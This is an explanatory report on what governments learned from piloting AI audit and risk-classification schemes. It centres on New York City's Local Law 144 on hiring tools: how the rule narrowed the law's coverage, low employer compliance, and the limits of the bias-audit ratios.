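# What governments learned from piloting AI audit and risk classification schemes

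## What the pilots were and how to judge them

Since 2019, several governments have tried ways of checking artificial intelligence (AI) systems by auditing them, sorting them by risk or letting companies test them under a regulator's supervision. Canada's federal government began with its own automated systems. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires employers to have certain hiring software checked for bias, while Singapore and the United Kingdom invited companies to volunteer products for testing. These governments had little earlier practice to copy. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that laws had rarely required AI audits before.

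A pilot here means any first trial, including a first-of-its-kind law already in force that other governments watched as a test. *Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), a review of government pilots for the Cabinet Office, argues for a stricter use of the word, limited to rigorous evaluations that come before national roll-out, while officials can still change the policy. New York's law would fail that standard because it applied to every covered employer in the city at once. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021) comes a little closer because it provides for an automatic review every six months. Jowell also found departments calling things pilots when the policy was already fixed, so the loose usage is not unique to AI.

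### Audits, assessments, classifications and sandboxes

The terms overlap and lawmakers use them loosely, though workable distinctions exist. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that "algorithmic audit" has no settled definition and that, depending on the legal text, "audit" may mean an organisation's assessment of itself or a review by outsiders with access to the data.

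An audit is a systematic examination of a system or organisation, usually against criteria fixed in advance. If a company uses software to choose which job applicants to interview, an auditor might use last year's records to compare the share of female applicants the software chose with the share of male applicants it chose. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) calls this a bias audit and distinguishes it from a compliance audit, which checks whether an organisation has followed the law and its own policies. Software can favour men even when the company's paperwork is in order. In New York law, "bias audit" has the narrower meaning of a yearly independent calculation of outcomes by sex and race.

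Auditors also differ in their relationship to the organisation they examine. Cen and Alur call auditors internal if they work for the organisation, external if it hires them under contract, and third-party if it does not hire them, as with regulators or journalists. They class New York's bias auditors as external.

An impact assessment is an evaluation of how a system will affect people, usually done before anyone uses the system. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) describes the typical method as a set of prompts that developers and others work through in documents, workshops or discussions. A risk assessment is nearly the same, but covers only harmful outcomes and their likelihood. The names don't reliably distinguish the two. Canada officially describes its algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire for automated decision systems in federal government, as a "risk assessment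 tool".

In practice, audits and assessments differ mostly in the evidence they produce. The auditor of the hiring software gets figures on what the software did. An assessment collects people's answers about what a system might do, and its accuracy depends on how much they know and how candid they are, so the choice of people matters a good deal. In Canada, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, the project team itself judges which risks deserve priority, whereas in an assessment process for Britain's National Health Service, a panel of patients, doctors and nurses does so. An audit can also form part of an assessment. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), an earlier guide from the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, classes bias audits and regulatory inspections as audits, and risk assessments and impact evaluations as impact assessments.

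Risk classification sorts systems into grades and attaches duties to each grade. Canada's questionnaire produces an impact level from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact), which determines the safeguards a department must put in place, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires systems in its high-risk class to go through a check against the Act's requirements before they reach the market. A grade reflects what is at stake in the decision, together with features such as the data and the design. It indicates very little about how often the system gets things right, so a system with a high grade may work perfectly well.

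A regulatory sandbox is a limited trial in which firms test a product with a regulator's advice or supervision. According to Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, the regulator usually announces entry conditions, firms apply, and the regulator picks a small group of them to test their products for a fixed period, which was six to twelve months in the British cases. Some sandboxes suspend particular rules for the participants, while others only offer tailored advice on compliance. The French data protection regulator ran an advice-only sandbox, so its participants still had to obey European data protection law in full.

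The Oeko-Institut's *Regulatory Experiments Guide for Public Administrations* separates sandboxes, which test an innovation, from trials that test a new rule, such as a different traffic law in one district. Most real cases mix the two, according to the guide, but what a sandbox tests limits what a regulator can learn from it. If the participants work under existing law with some extra advice, the regulator can learn where that law confuses people or fits the product badly, but not how firms would behave under a law that no participant had to obey.

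### The four schemes

**New York City.** Local Law 144 dates from 2021 and took effect on 1 January 2023, with enforcement from 5 July that year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. It covers employers and employment agencies that use automated employment decision tools in the city. These are, roughly, software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers and agencies may not use such a tool without a bias audit from the past year, a public summary of the results and a notice to candidates.

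**Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making** took effect on 1 April 2019 under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, and federal departments had a year to comply. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies to departments that fully or partly automate an administrative decision using systems they developed or procured after April 2020. Those departments must complete the algorithmic impact assessment and publish the result. The directive does not cover private companies or government AI that plays no part in administrative decisions.

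**Singapore.** The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, introduced AI Verify in 2022 as a voluntary toolkit for technical testing, which means running defined tests on an AI application and recording how it performs. In February 2025 the agency and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot is also voluntary and brings specialist testing companies together with firms whose generative AI applications are already in real use (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, 2025).

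**United Kingdom.** Several regulators have run sandboxes, each for its own field. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, ran the first from 2015 and added AI Live Testing, a scheme for AI, in 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, opened one in 2019, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency started the AI Airlock for medical AI in 2024. Firms choose whether to apply, but the ordinary law on their products binds them either way.

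New York's law and Canada's directive were binding rules from the start, while Singapore's AI Verify and the British sandboxes are voluntary. A binding rule here means a statute, regulation or government directive that those it covers must follow. Simply counting the pilots that "turned into law" would be misleading, because New York's and Canada's schemes were already binding on their first day. For those two, the open questions are whether their own governments amended the rules in the light of experience and whether other governments adopted them. For Singapore and the United Kingdom, the question is whether anything that firms did by choice later became a duty.

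Whether a scheme is compulsory or voluntary also affects who takes part. A compulsory scheme reaches reluctant organisations, so it can reveal avoidance. Volunteers have some reason to take part, and in sandboxes the regulator also selects among them. Ranchordás lists entry conditions from the financial sector, including genuine innovation, readiness to test and sufficient resources. Firms that meet all of these are probably better organised than the average firm a later law would cover.

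### What makes the evidence usable

Jowell divides pilots into impact pilots, which test whether a policy has the effect its makers want, and process pilots, which test how best to run it. For a hiring law, an impact pilot would test whether hiring becomes fairer, while a process pilot might test whether employers can collect the data an auditor needs. PIRU, a British policy research unit, also lists early implementation and demonstration to others among the purposes of piloting. Governments can learn a lot about process from a scheme and nothing about its impact, and much confusion comes from mistaking one kind of result for the other.

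One of the four properties that make a pilot's results usable is a known number of covered systems. If twenty employers publish audits, compliance is high if the law covers twenty-two employers but very low if it covers two thousand. When the British government piloted a wage supplement called Earnings Top-Up in eight areas from 1996, evaluators could tell that it reached only a low percentage of eligible workers because they had an estimate of how many workers were eligible.

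A pilot also needs a comparison group or a baseline. The New Deal for Lone Parents, a British job advice programme that began in eight areas in 1997, randomly assigned parents to receive an early invitation or not. Evaluators estimated that only about 20 per cent of the jobs that participants found were additional to those they would have found anyway. Without the comparison group, officials could have credited the programme with all of them. Ranchordás recommends running the comparison at the same time as the trial, and cites as a warning a Dutch experiment with deregulated dental prices, which the government applied to the whole country at once, leaving no comparison group. A before-and-after baseline is weaker because other things change in the meantime, but it is much better than none.

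Governments also have to publish the results of pilots. The officials and ministers whom Jowell's team interviewed broadly agreed that publication stops governments from burying inconvenient findings. Jowell proposed that departments announce the release timetable in advance, and he wanted a pilot that exposes a flawed policy to count as a success. Departments should publish their methods too, because readers need to know what a percentage is based on to interpret it.

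The remaining property is an evaluator independent of the scheme. Jowell advised the ministers and civil servants closest to a policy to keep their distance from decisions about a pilot's methods and the release of its findings. Sandboxes are at a disadvantage here because, as Ranchordás describes them, the regulator that organises the trial also evaluates it. France's Council of State, the government's legal adviser and highest administrative court, recommended in 2019 that an inspectorate, a council of scientists and administrators or some other expert body carry out the evaluation. An evaluator's independence is different from an auditor's. A New York bias auditor must be independent of the employer and the vendor but examines a piece of software, so a separate evaluator is needed to assess whether the law works.

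How much evidence a finding needs depends on the conclusion drawn from it. If one department cannot understand a question on a form, the question needs rewriting, and a control group would add little. A claim about how often something happens requires a count, and a claim that the scheme caused an improvement requires a comparison. A regulator's own report is often the best source on practical problems but a poor source on whether its scheme succeeded.

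### When a finding shaped a rule

A pilot may produce good evidence without affecting policy, and a government may extend a policy for reasons unrelated to its pilot. Scotland piloted drug treatment orders, a sentence for offenders who commit crimes to pay for drugs, in Glasgow and Fife. The interim results were encouraging, and national roll-out began in September 2001. According to Jowell's case study, it began that early partly because of the earlier roll-out in England and Wales and pressure in the Scottish Parliament. Earnings Top-Up was never extended nationally because a new government preferred other measures, but its lessons improved the design of later policies.

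A stricter test is therefore needed. A finding shaped a rule if the rule or its official explanation cites the finding, or if drafting records, such as successive drafts, replies to consultations and committee papers, show that officials changed the rule because of it.

A similarity between two schemes doesn't prove that one government learned from the other. Two governments may both require a yearly audit because both borrowed the idea from company accounts. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that impact assessments have a long history in finance, data protection and environmental studies. A questionnaire that resembles Canada's may therefore come from any of these fields.

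The test will miss some influence, because officials talk to each other and read reports they never cite, and outsiders can't trace all of this. It can also find influence where there was none, since a citation may be only for show. The French Council of State found that authorities had used some experiments to support decisions they had already made, and had extended some measures before the trial ended. A citation is therefore stronger evidence when the finding came before the decision and bears on a specific clause.

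Jowell reports a study of American officials and staff who ran welfare programmes, which concluded that policy trials had considerable influence on how agencies operated and less on policy itself. The definitions, forms and deadlines in AI schemes are therefore worth examining closely, because a pilot may have changed them even if it had no effect on the decision to legislate.

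## Which hiring tools New York's law covers

New York's law grew out of attempts to make the city government disclose its own use of algorithms. Wright, Muenster and colleagues call those attempts longstanding but troubled in *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months by researchers at Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports. In early 2020 City Council member Laurie Cumbo sponsored a bill on the hiring software that private employers use. The bill became Local Law 144 in late 2021.

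The law left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which needed longer than planned. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the department published drafts of its rule on 23 September and 23 December 2022 and held a public hearing on each. It adopted the final version in April 2023. It first postponed enforcement from 1 January to 15 April 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Updates Proposed Rules & Announces Public Hearing* (2023), and later to 5 July. The department published answers to frequently asked questions on 29 June, six days before enforcement began.

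### The duties

An employer must obtain the bias audit yearly and post a summary of it on the employment section of its website before using the tool for hiring or promotion. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group by sex and race, the rate at which the tool selected each group or scored it highly, and the impact ratios (each group's rate divided by the highest group's rate). The employer must keep the summary online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

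Employers must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. They can post the notice on their website, include it in the job advertisement, or send it by letter or email. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, if there is one, but DCWP's rule does not require employers to offer one.

The law sets no minimum audit result, so this law doesn't stop an employer from using a tool that does badly. Wright and colleagues infer that lawmakers expected job seekers to read the audits and avoid biased tools, which would lead employers and vendors to adopt fairer ones. That depends on job seekers finding the audits, but the city keeps no central register of them. Most employers lease the software from vendors, but the law's duties fall only on employers because the city has no power over developers based elsewhere.

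### How the rule narrowed the law

The statute's own definition, which Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* quotes in full, is broad. It covers any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, and serves "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about employment. On an ordinary reading, a score that a recruiter consults alongside a CV and an interview would substantially assist the decision.

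DCWP's first draft ruled that reading out. Proskauer's *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law* (2022) noted at the time that the draft narrowed some of the law's broader wording. Under the final rule, a tool substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer does one of the following:

1. relies solely on the tool's output and considers nothing else;
2. uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
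3. uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a human decision.

The first draft also covered output used to modify a conclusion, according to the employment law firm Littler, whereas the final text mentions only overruling one. A recruiter who moves a candidate from the bottom of the shortlist to the top after seeing a high score has modified a conclusion but arguably not overruled one. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the law probably covers a tool only if its output is the most significant factor in the decision or the only one.

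DCWP said it changed the definition in the second draft to give it "greater focus". Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2023) reports that many people who responded to that draft criticised or commented on the narrowed definition. The department then widened a different part of it. The draft had covered only techniques that developers refine through cross-validation (checking a model against data held back from building it) or with training and testing data. Proskauer points out that the final rule dropped that requirement. The rule still requires that a computer at least partly choose which inputs matter and how much, so a filter that a recruiter sets to reject every applicant without a nursing licence would probably fall outside the definition. The change brought in more kinds of software, but an employer has duties only if it uses the software in one of the three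 listed ways.

The rule also counts as candidates only people who have applied for a specific job. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022) objected that the statute's audit requirement had no such limit, and that the draft left out tools that target job advertisements or search CV databases and social media for recruits. DCWP kept the limit. Littler reports that, in its published answers, DCWP says the law covers a tool only when the employer uses it on people who have already applied. Software that decides who sees an advertisement therefore needs no audit, though it can considerably shape the pool of applicants. The audit requirement does cover early screening of applicants. In DCWP's example, an employer that uses a tool to sort CVs and schedule interviews needs an audit even though people make the final choice.

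### The same software at two employers

Suppose a hospital and a bank license the same CV-scoring software. Each gives applicants an overall mark out of 100, made up of the software's score, a recruiter's rating and a skills test, and interviews everyone with 65 or more. Their weights differ:

| | Software score | Recruiter's rating | Skills test | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 50% | 30% | 20% | Yes |
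| Bank | 30% | 40% | 30% | No, unless the score overrules other conclusions |

The hospital gives its software more weight than any other criterion, so it must have the software audited, publish a summary and notify applicants. The bank has none of these duties because it gives the most weight to its recruiter. An employer that weighted the three criteria equally would also fall outside the law, since none would outweigh the others. The hospital could leave the law's scope without changing its software by setting the weights to 40, 41 (for the recruiter) and 19.

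The software's score can still determine who gets an interview at the bank. An applicant with 80 from the recruiter and 80 on the test has 56 points before the software's score is added. If the software gives her 40, she ends with 68 and gets the interview, but if it gives her 20, she ends with 62 and does not. One could argue that the score has then overruled the recruiter and the test, though the bank could reply that it only counted the score as one of three criteria. DCWP's text is unclear on this point. In practice, the bank decides which reading applies, and the applicant never sees the weights.

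Employers that have never written down any weights have even more latitude. Wright and colleagues describe the definition as "an awkward mix of technical features and organizational features". They point out that a job seeker could encounter the same vendor's tool at two employers but be protected by an audit at only one, depending on how each employer describes its internal process.

### What the students found

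To see how employers had responded, the researchers randomly sampled 391 employers from a list of 511. Most of the list came from the Cornell careers office's records of who had hired recent graduates. The researchers added the 100 top-ranked internship providers, as well as employers from a pilot search that had found audits in the law's first month. Including the employers from the pilot search probably raised the number of audits in the main study.

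Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students searched for audit reports and notices as a job seeker might. After an hour of training, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed. They recorded anything that might be relevant, and the researchers removed the false positives. Consumer Reports also emailed the employers twice to ask what the students had missed, and found two more audit reports that way.

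Of the 391 employers, 18 (5 per cent) had posted an audit report and 13 (3 per cent) a notice. Only 11 had posted both in a form that complied with the law as the researchers understood it. Employers without a current vacancy in the city had less reason to post anything, but excluding them changes the results little. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs there, the students found 14 audits and 12 notices.

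Even where the documents existed, they were hard to find. Students who failed to find a notice within the half hour had clicked through 17 pages on average, and those who failed to find an audit report had clicked through 19. Some employers put the material in the website footer, others in a careers FAQ or behind a drop-down menu, often among privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits. Only 31 per cent of the records that students identified as possible audit reports were audit reports. One employer had published an audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool.

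A job seeker who did find a report would have learned little from it. Several employers had posted the same document as their vendor, so only 13 of the 18 reports were distinct, and Wright and colleagues judged that none explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Most were tables of rates and ratios, and nearly all the ratios were above the level below which discrimination is usually suspected. The reports also gave no figures for human recruiters, so an applicant worried about a tool's ratio could not know whether a person would treat her any better. These findings count heavily against the reasoning behind the law, however many employers it covers. Trained students given a set task and half an hour usually failed to find the information, and an ordinary applicant with twenty applications to send would surely do worse.

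### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law or means that the law does not apply. The study therefore does not show that 95 per cent of the employers were breaking the law. The term describes what the public knows, and each employer is still either complying or not. The researchers list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, which have different consequences under DCWP's rule.

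| Possible reason | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use an automated employment decision tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes |
| It uses a tool but has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if it has decided wrongly |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has had an audit done but withholds the results to limit its legal risk | Yes, if it uses the tool |
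| It sends its notice by email or post | No, though this explains only a missing notice |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

Nobody outside the companies knows how many employers the law covers, so the share that breaks it is unknown. If the law covered only the 18 employers that posted audits, the share would be zero. If it covered 100 of the 391, including those 18, the share would be 82 per cent, and if it covered all 391, 95 per cent. The students' findings are consistent with all three figures. Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, but no reliable figure exists for the share of employers that use it, let alone the share that use it in one of the ways DCWP lists.

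The 18 may also include employers that had no duty to publish, such as the one with the disclaimer. A company may publish an audit as a precaution, or to look better than its competitors.

The employers' own answers help only a little. Of the 26 that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The published results do not show how many of these had no such software and how many may have had it but judged it exempt. Companies that knew they were in breach had little reason to reply. Of the remaining three, two supplied an audit. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply.

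The sample covers employers that hire Cornell students, which mostly offer professional jobs, and warehouses or restaurants may use hiring software quite differently. The students submitted no applications, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. This makes the count of notices less reliable than the count of audits, which employers must post publicly. The search was also done only about four months into enforcement, and more employers may have published since. But state auditors still called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

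### Whether employers should decide

There is a reasonable case for letting employers judge whether the law applies to them. Regulators in many fields allow this kind of self-assessment, as Wright and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer knows best how much weight its recruiters give a score. A narrow definition also gives companies a reason to rely less on software if doing so lets them avoid the audit.

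Employers and their advisers also worried that a broader law would cover too much. In comments collected by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), Mike Fetzer warned that even the first draft could cover many tools that nobody would ordinarily call AI. Jeff Tomkowitz (2026) made a similar complaint for the US Chamber of Commerce about a newer set of city AI bills, arguing in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* that broad definitions could include routine business software. Coverage can place a considerable burden on employers. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, wrote in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in one financial year, and that waiting ten business days before using its software would prolong staff shortages.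 Another commenter described the alternative as a recruiter who glances at a CV for ten seconds and leaves no record of the reasons. Applicants might be worse off if a broad law drove employers back to that kind of screening.

Wright and colleagues would nevertheless remove most of employers' discretion. They propose covering any system that produces a simplified score or ranking from job seekers' data, whatever the employer does with it, and having employers publish their audits in one common repository. Outsiders could then tell from the product alone whether an employer needed an audit. But employers would have to pay for audits even of scores that their recruiters barely look at.

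The arguments for discretion justify a narrow definition much better than they justify letting exempt employers go undisclosed. The city could keep its definition and still require each employer that uses scoring software to name the product and state why it is exempt. Some employers already volunteer similar statements. The students found several assuring applicants that the company did not rely solely on automated tools. That isn't enough to exempt a tool, because the law also applies when a tool's score counts for more than any other criterion.

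## How New York's bias audits measure bias

Employers who accept that the law covers their hiring tool have to publish a table of rates and ratios. Few have done so, but researchers have collected enough audits to show what the ratios measure and how far readers can rely on them.

### Rates and ratios

If the tool selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each group by sex and race. If it scores candidates, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, which DCWP defines as the share of a group that scores above the median for all candidates. The impact ratio is each group's rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one.

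- Selection rate = candidates in the group whom the tool selects ÷ all candidates in the group
- Scoring rate = candidates in the group who score above the overall median ÷ all candidates in the group
- Impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest rate of any group

The most successful group has a ratio of 1, and lower ratios mean larger gaps. Auditors calculate these ratios separately for sex, race and combinations of the two, such as Black women. DCWP takes its categories from a federal form with two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, so a full audit of one tool contains at least 23 ratios (2 + 7 + 14).

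Combining sex and race can change the ratios considerably. In one of DCWP's worked examples, an employer uses software to score 168 applicants for "culture fit". The ratio for women is 0.82, but for Asian women it is 0.33, because only a quarter of them score above the median, compared with three-quarters of Hispanic men. An audit that reported sex and race separately would miss the size of that gap, a failure that Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, calls fairness gerrymandering. However, the example includes only 12 Asian women. If three more of them had scored above the median, their ratio would have been 0.67.

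### No pass mark

The usual benchmark for an impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, which comes from US federal guidelines of 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages the group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a ratio below 0.8 can still defend its procedure by showing that it is relevant to the job, and a claim can still succeed if the ratio is above 0.8.

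New York adopted the impact ratio but not the four-fifths rule, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. DCWP notes in its published answers that other laws against discrimination still apply.

The federal government is withdrawing from much of this field. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the report from which DCWP takes its sex and race categories. It also plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the 1978 guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the proposal to the White House for review. The audits could continue, because DCWP's rule contains its own formula for the impact ratio. But the rule defines its categories as those that employers must report on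 the federal form, so if that duty ends, the city will probably need to write its own list.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

An auditor can count only applicants whose sex and race are on record, and many applicants decline to give them. The auditor leaves these people out of the calculation but must state how many there were. DCWP added this reporting requirement to the final rule after public comments. Employers may not infer the missing information.

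Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. If another 30 people applied without stating their sex, the published ratio would still be 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, work out how far the true ratio could lie from the published one. For a group with *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and with *x* applicants unknown, the bounds are:

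*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

Both bounds assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group, but the lower bound assumes that the tool rejected them all and the upper bound that it selected them all. The table applies these assumptions to the example and adds a milder version in which only half of the 30 unknown applicants are women, as among the known applicants. The men's rate stays at 0.5 throughout.

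| Assumption about the 30 applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The audit ignores them | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All are women, none selected | 40/130 = 0.31 | 0.62 |
| All are women, all selected | 70/130 = 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Half are women, none of them selected | 40/115 = 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Half are women, all of them selected | 55/115 = 0.48 | 0.96 |

The ratio can exceed 1 here only because the method keeps men as the comparison group. DCWP's formula would compare both groups with women, the most successful group, giving women a ratio of 1 and men a ratio of 0.93.

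The widest bounds are deliberately extreme, since 30 applicants of unknown sex will almost never all be women. The milder assumption may also be wrong, because people who decline to state their sex or race may differ from those who answer. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed research on how employers collect such data and thought it unlikely that the two groups would have the same make-up.

They recommend that auditors also report how the tool treated applicants of unknown sex or race. If the auditor in the example reported that the tool selected 15 of the 30, the ratio would be 0.85 even if all 30 were women, instead of anywhere from 0.62 to 1.08. An employer that knows whom its tool assessed should usually have this number already, so the requirement would add little work.

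### What the published audits report

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. Information on sex or race was missing for some applicants in 83 per cent of the audits, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The researchers applied their bounds to the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing information. On the widest assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios in those audits could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28 per cent if the applicants with missing information had the same make-up as the others.

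The 70 and 28 per cent figures show what is possible given the missing data, and the 53 per cent includes audits in which one small group had a ratio just below 0.8, so none of these percentages estimates how many tools discriminate. No comparison by sex alone produced a ratio below 0.8. Among the sets of results that contained a ratio that low, 41 per cent had a non-white group whose rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The others followed no clear pattern.

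Auditors also applied the formula differently. In 54 per cent of the audits at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Most of these audits came from one firm, whose way of combining data sometimes led it to divide by the rate of a group other than the most successful one. The analysis of ratios excluded two tools, one that checks coding tests for plagiarism and one that analyses images of candidates, because candidates do not want to be "selected" by them, so comparing their ratios with those of other tools would be misleading.

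*Null Compliance*, a study by Wright and colleagues from a year earlier, gives a much more favourable impression. Its 13 distinct reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which nine were below 0.8, so 97.7 per cent met the four-fifths rule. These counts are a better guide than the paper's statement that 96 per cent of published audit reports had ratios above 0.8. No whole number of reports out of 13 comes to 96 per cent, and if the figure referred to ratios instead, about 15 would have been below 0.8. Later work has repeated the 96 per cent figure, including *Auditing the Audits* and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of Barcelona's public employment agency.

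Much of the gap between 2 per cent and 53 per cent arises because Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, while the 53 per cent counts audits with at least one low ratio. If every ratio independently had a 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, about 42 per cent of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. Low ratios probably cluster in the same audits, which would make that share smaller, so the difference in units is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The later collection also covers another year and includes audits that vendors posted themselves.

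Selective publication may account for some of the remainder. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because publishing it could give evidence to someone suing them and the law offers no protection in return.

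This would make both collections look better than the market as a whole. It would help explain the gap between them only if the employers that published first also had the best results. That is plausible, but neither study tests it.

### Small groups

One person can change a small group's ratio a great deal. In another of DCWP's worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American and Alaska Native women, which gives them a ratio of 0.789, the only one in the example below 0.8. If the tool had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

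Several commenters on the draft rule, including the auditing company Holistic AI, raised the problem of small samples. The final rule lets auditors omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The 17 women in the example are 0.7 per cent of the applicants, so the auditor could leave out the only ratio that would attract attention. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20 per cent of impact ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

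*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) proposes abolishing the exemption. Both authors work for Eticas, which sells software for carrying out these audits. They cite census figures showing that Native American and Pacific Islander New Yorkers make up far less than 2 per cent of the city's population. Men and women of two or more races also fall below 2 per cent when counted separately, at 1.6 and 1.8 per cent. If applicants resemble the population, the same groups will be missing from the audits every year.

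Abolishing the exemption would bring back ratios that depend on one or two people. The threshold is flawed because it is a percentage, while the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people in the group. Two per cent of the 168 applicants in the "culture fit" example is about three, so the auditor has to report a ratio for a group of four. Two per cent of the 368,536 applications to NYU Langone Health is more than 7,300, so the auditor could leave out a group of 7,000, which is enough for a stable figure. A minimum number of people would serve DCWP's purpose better. Tomar ignores groups with fewer than 25 people in his test audits.

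The exemption also leaves out less information than it appears to, at least on paper. The auditor must still justify excluding a group and publish its number of applicants and its rate, so a reader can calculate the ratio with one division.

Readers would also benefit from knowing how much results for larger groups vary by chance. Tomar ran simulated audits on US census data in which the auditor had to recommend one of several methods for making a model fairer. Hiding some or all of the information on race and sex from the methods changed the recommendation in 37 per cent of comparisons. Repeating the audit with complete information, but with different random samples and settings, changed it in 54 per cent. These audits did not calculate New York's ratios, but a change in a tool's ratio from one year to the next also means little unless the reader knows how much the ratio varies by chance.

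### Whose data the audit uses

An audit should normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool has assessed real candidates. A company that has just bought a tool has no such records, and a small company may have too few. DCWP therefore allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

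Pooling gives larger samples but can hide a particular employer's results. Suppose a small company has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and its tool selects 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The ratio for women is 0.6. A large company has 900 of each and selects 450 of each, a ratio of 1. Together they select 500 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.96. Both companies may publish that pooled ratio, and an applicant to the small company would have no way to learn that its own ratio is 0.6.

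Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit included. They also found many identical results in different employers' reports on what seemed to be the same tools. The reports did not explain the matches, which may have occurred because the audits pooled data from several employers.

The data may also come from different kinds of work, since DCWP does not require the employers in a pool to have used the tool for the same type of job. Combining such data can hide disparities, as the Barcelona study shows. Women were 51.5 per cent of the people registered with the agency and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the ratio between the sexes was 0.79 in shortlisting for jobs with middling salaries and 0.76 for full-time jobs. *Applied and Filtered* presents this as a disparity that a New York audit would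 miss. The comparison is a little unfair, because New York's auditors examine the stage at which the tool operates and not the whole path from registration to hiring. But they need not break results down by salary or hours, so they could easily miss a similar disparity.

The law also does not limit how old the data can be or where they come from. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that the applicants in some audits were not New Yorkers, based on their racial make-up, and would restrict auditors to data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city. This would make the figures more relevant but the samples smaller, which would lead more employers to pool their data or do without real data.

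If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, an employer may use test data, which the rule defines only as data that are not historical. DCWP lets the auditor decide what counts as significant and sets no standard for test data. It says it did this to allow flexibility and let good practice develop in a new field. The summary must explain why the auditor used test data and where they came from.

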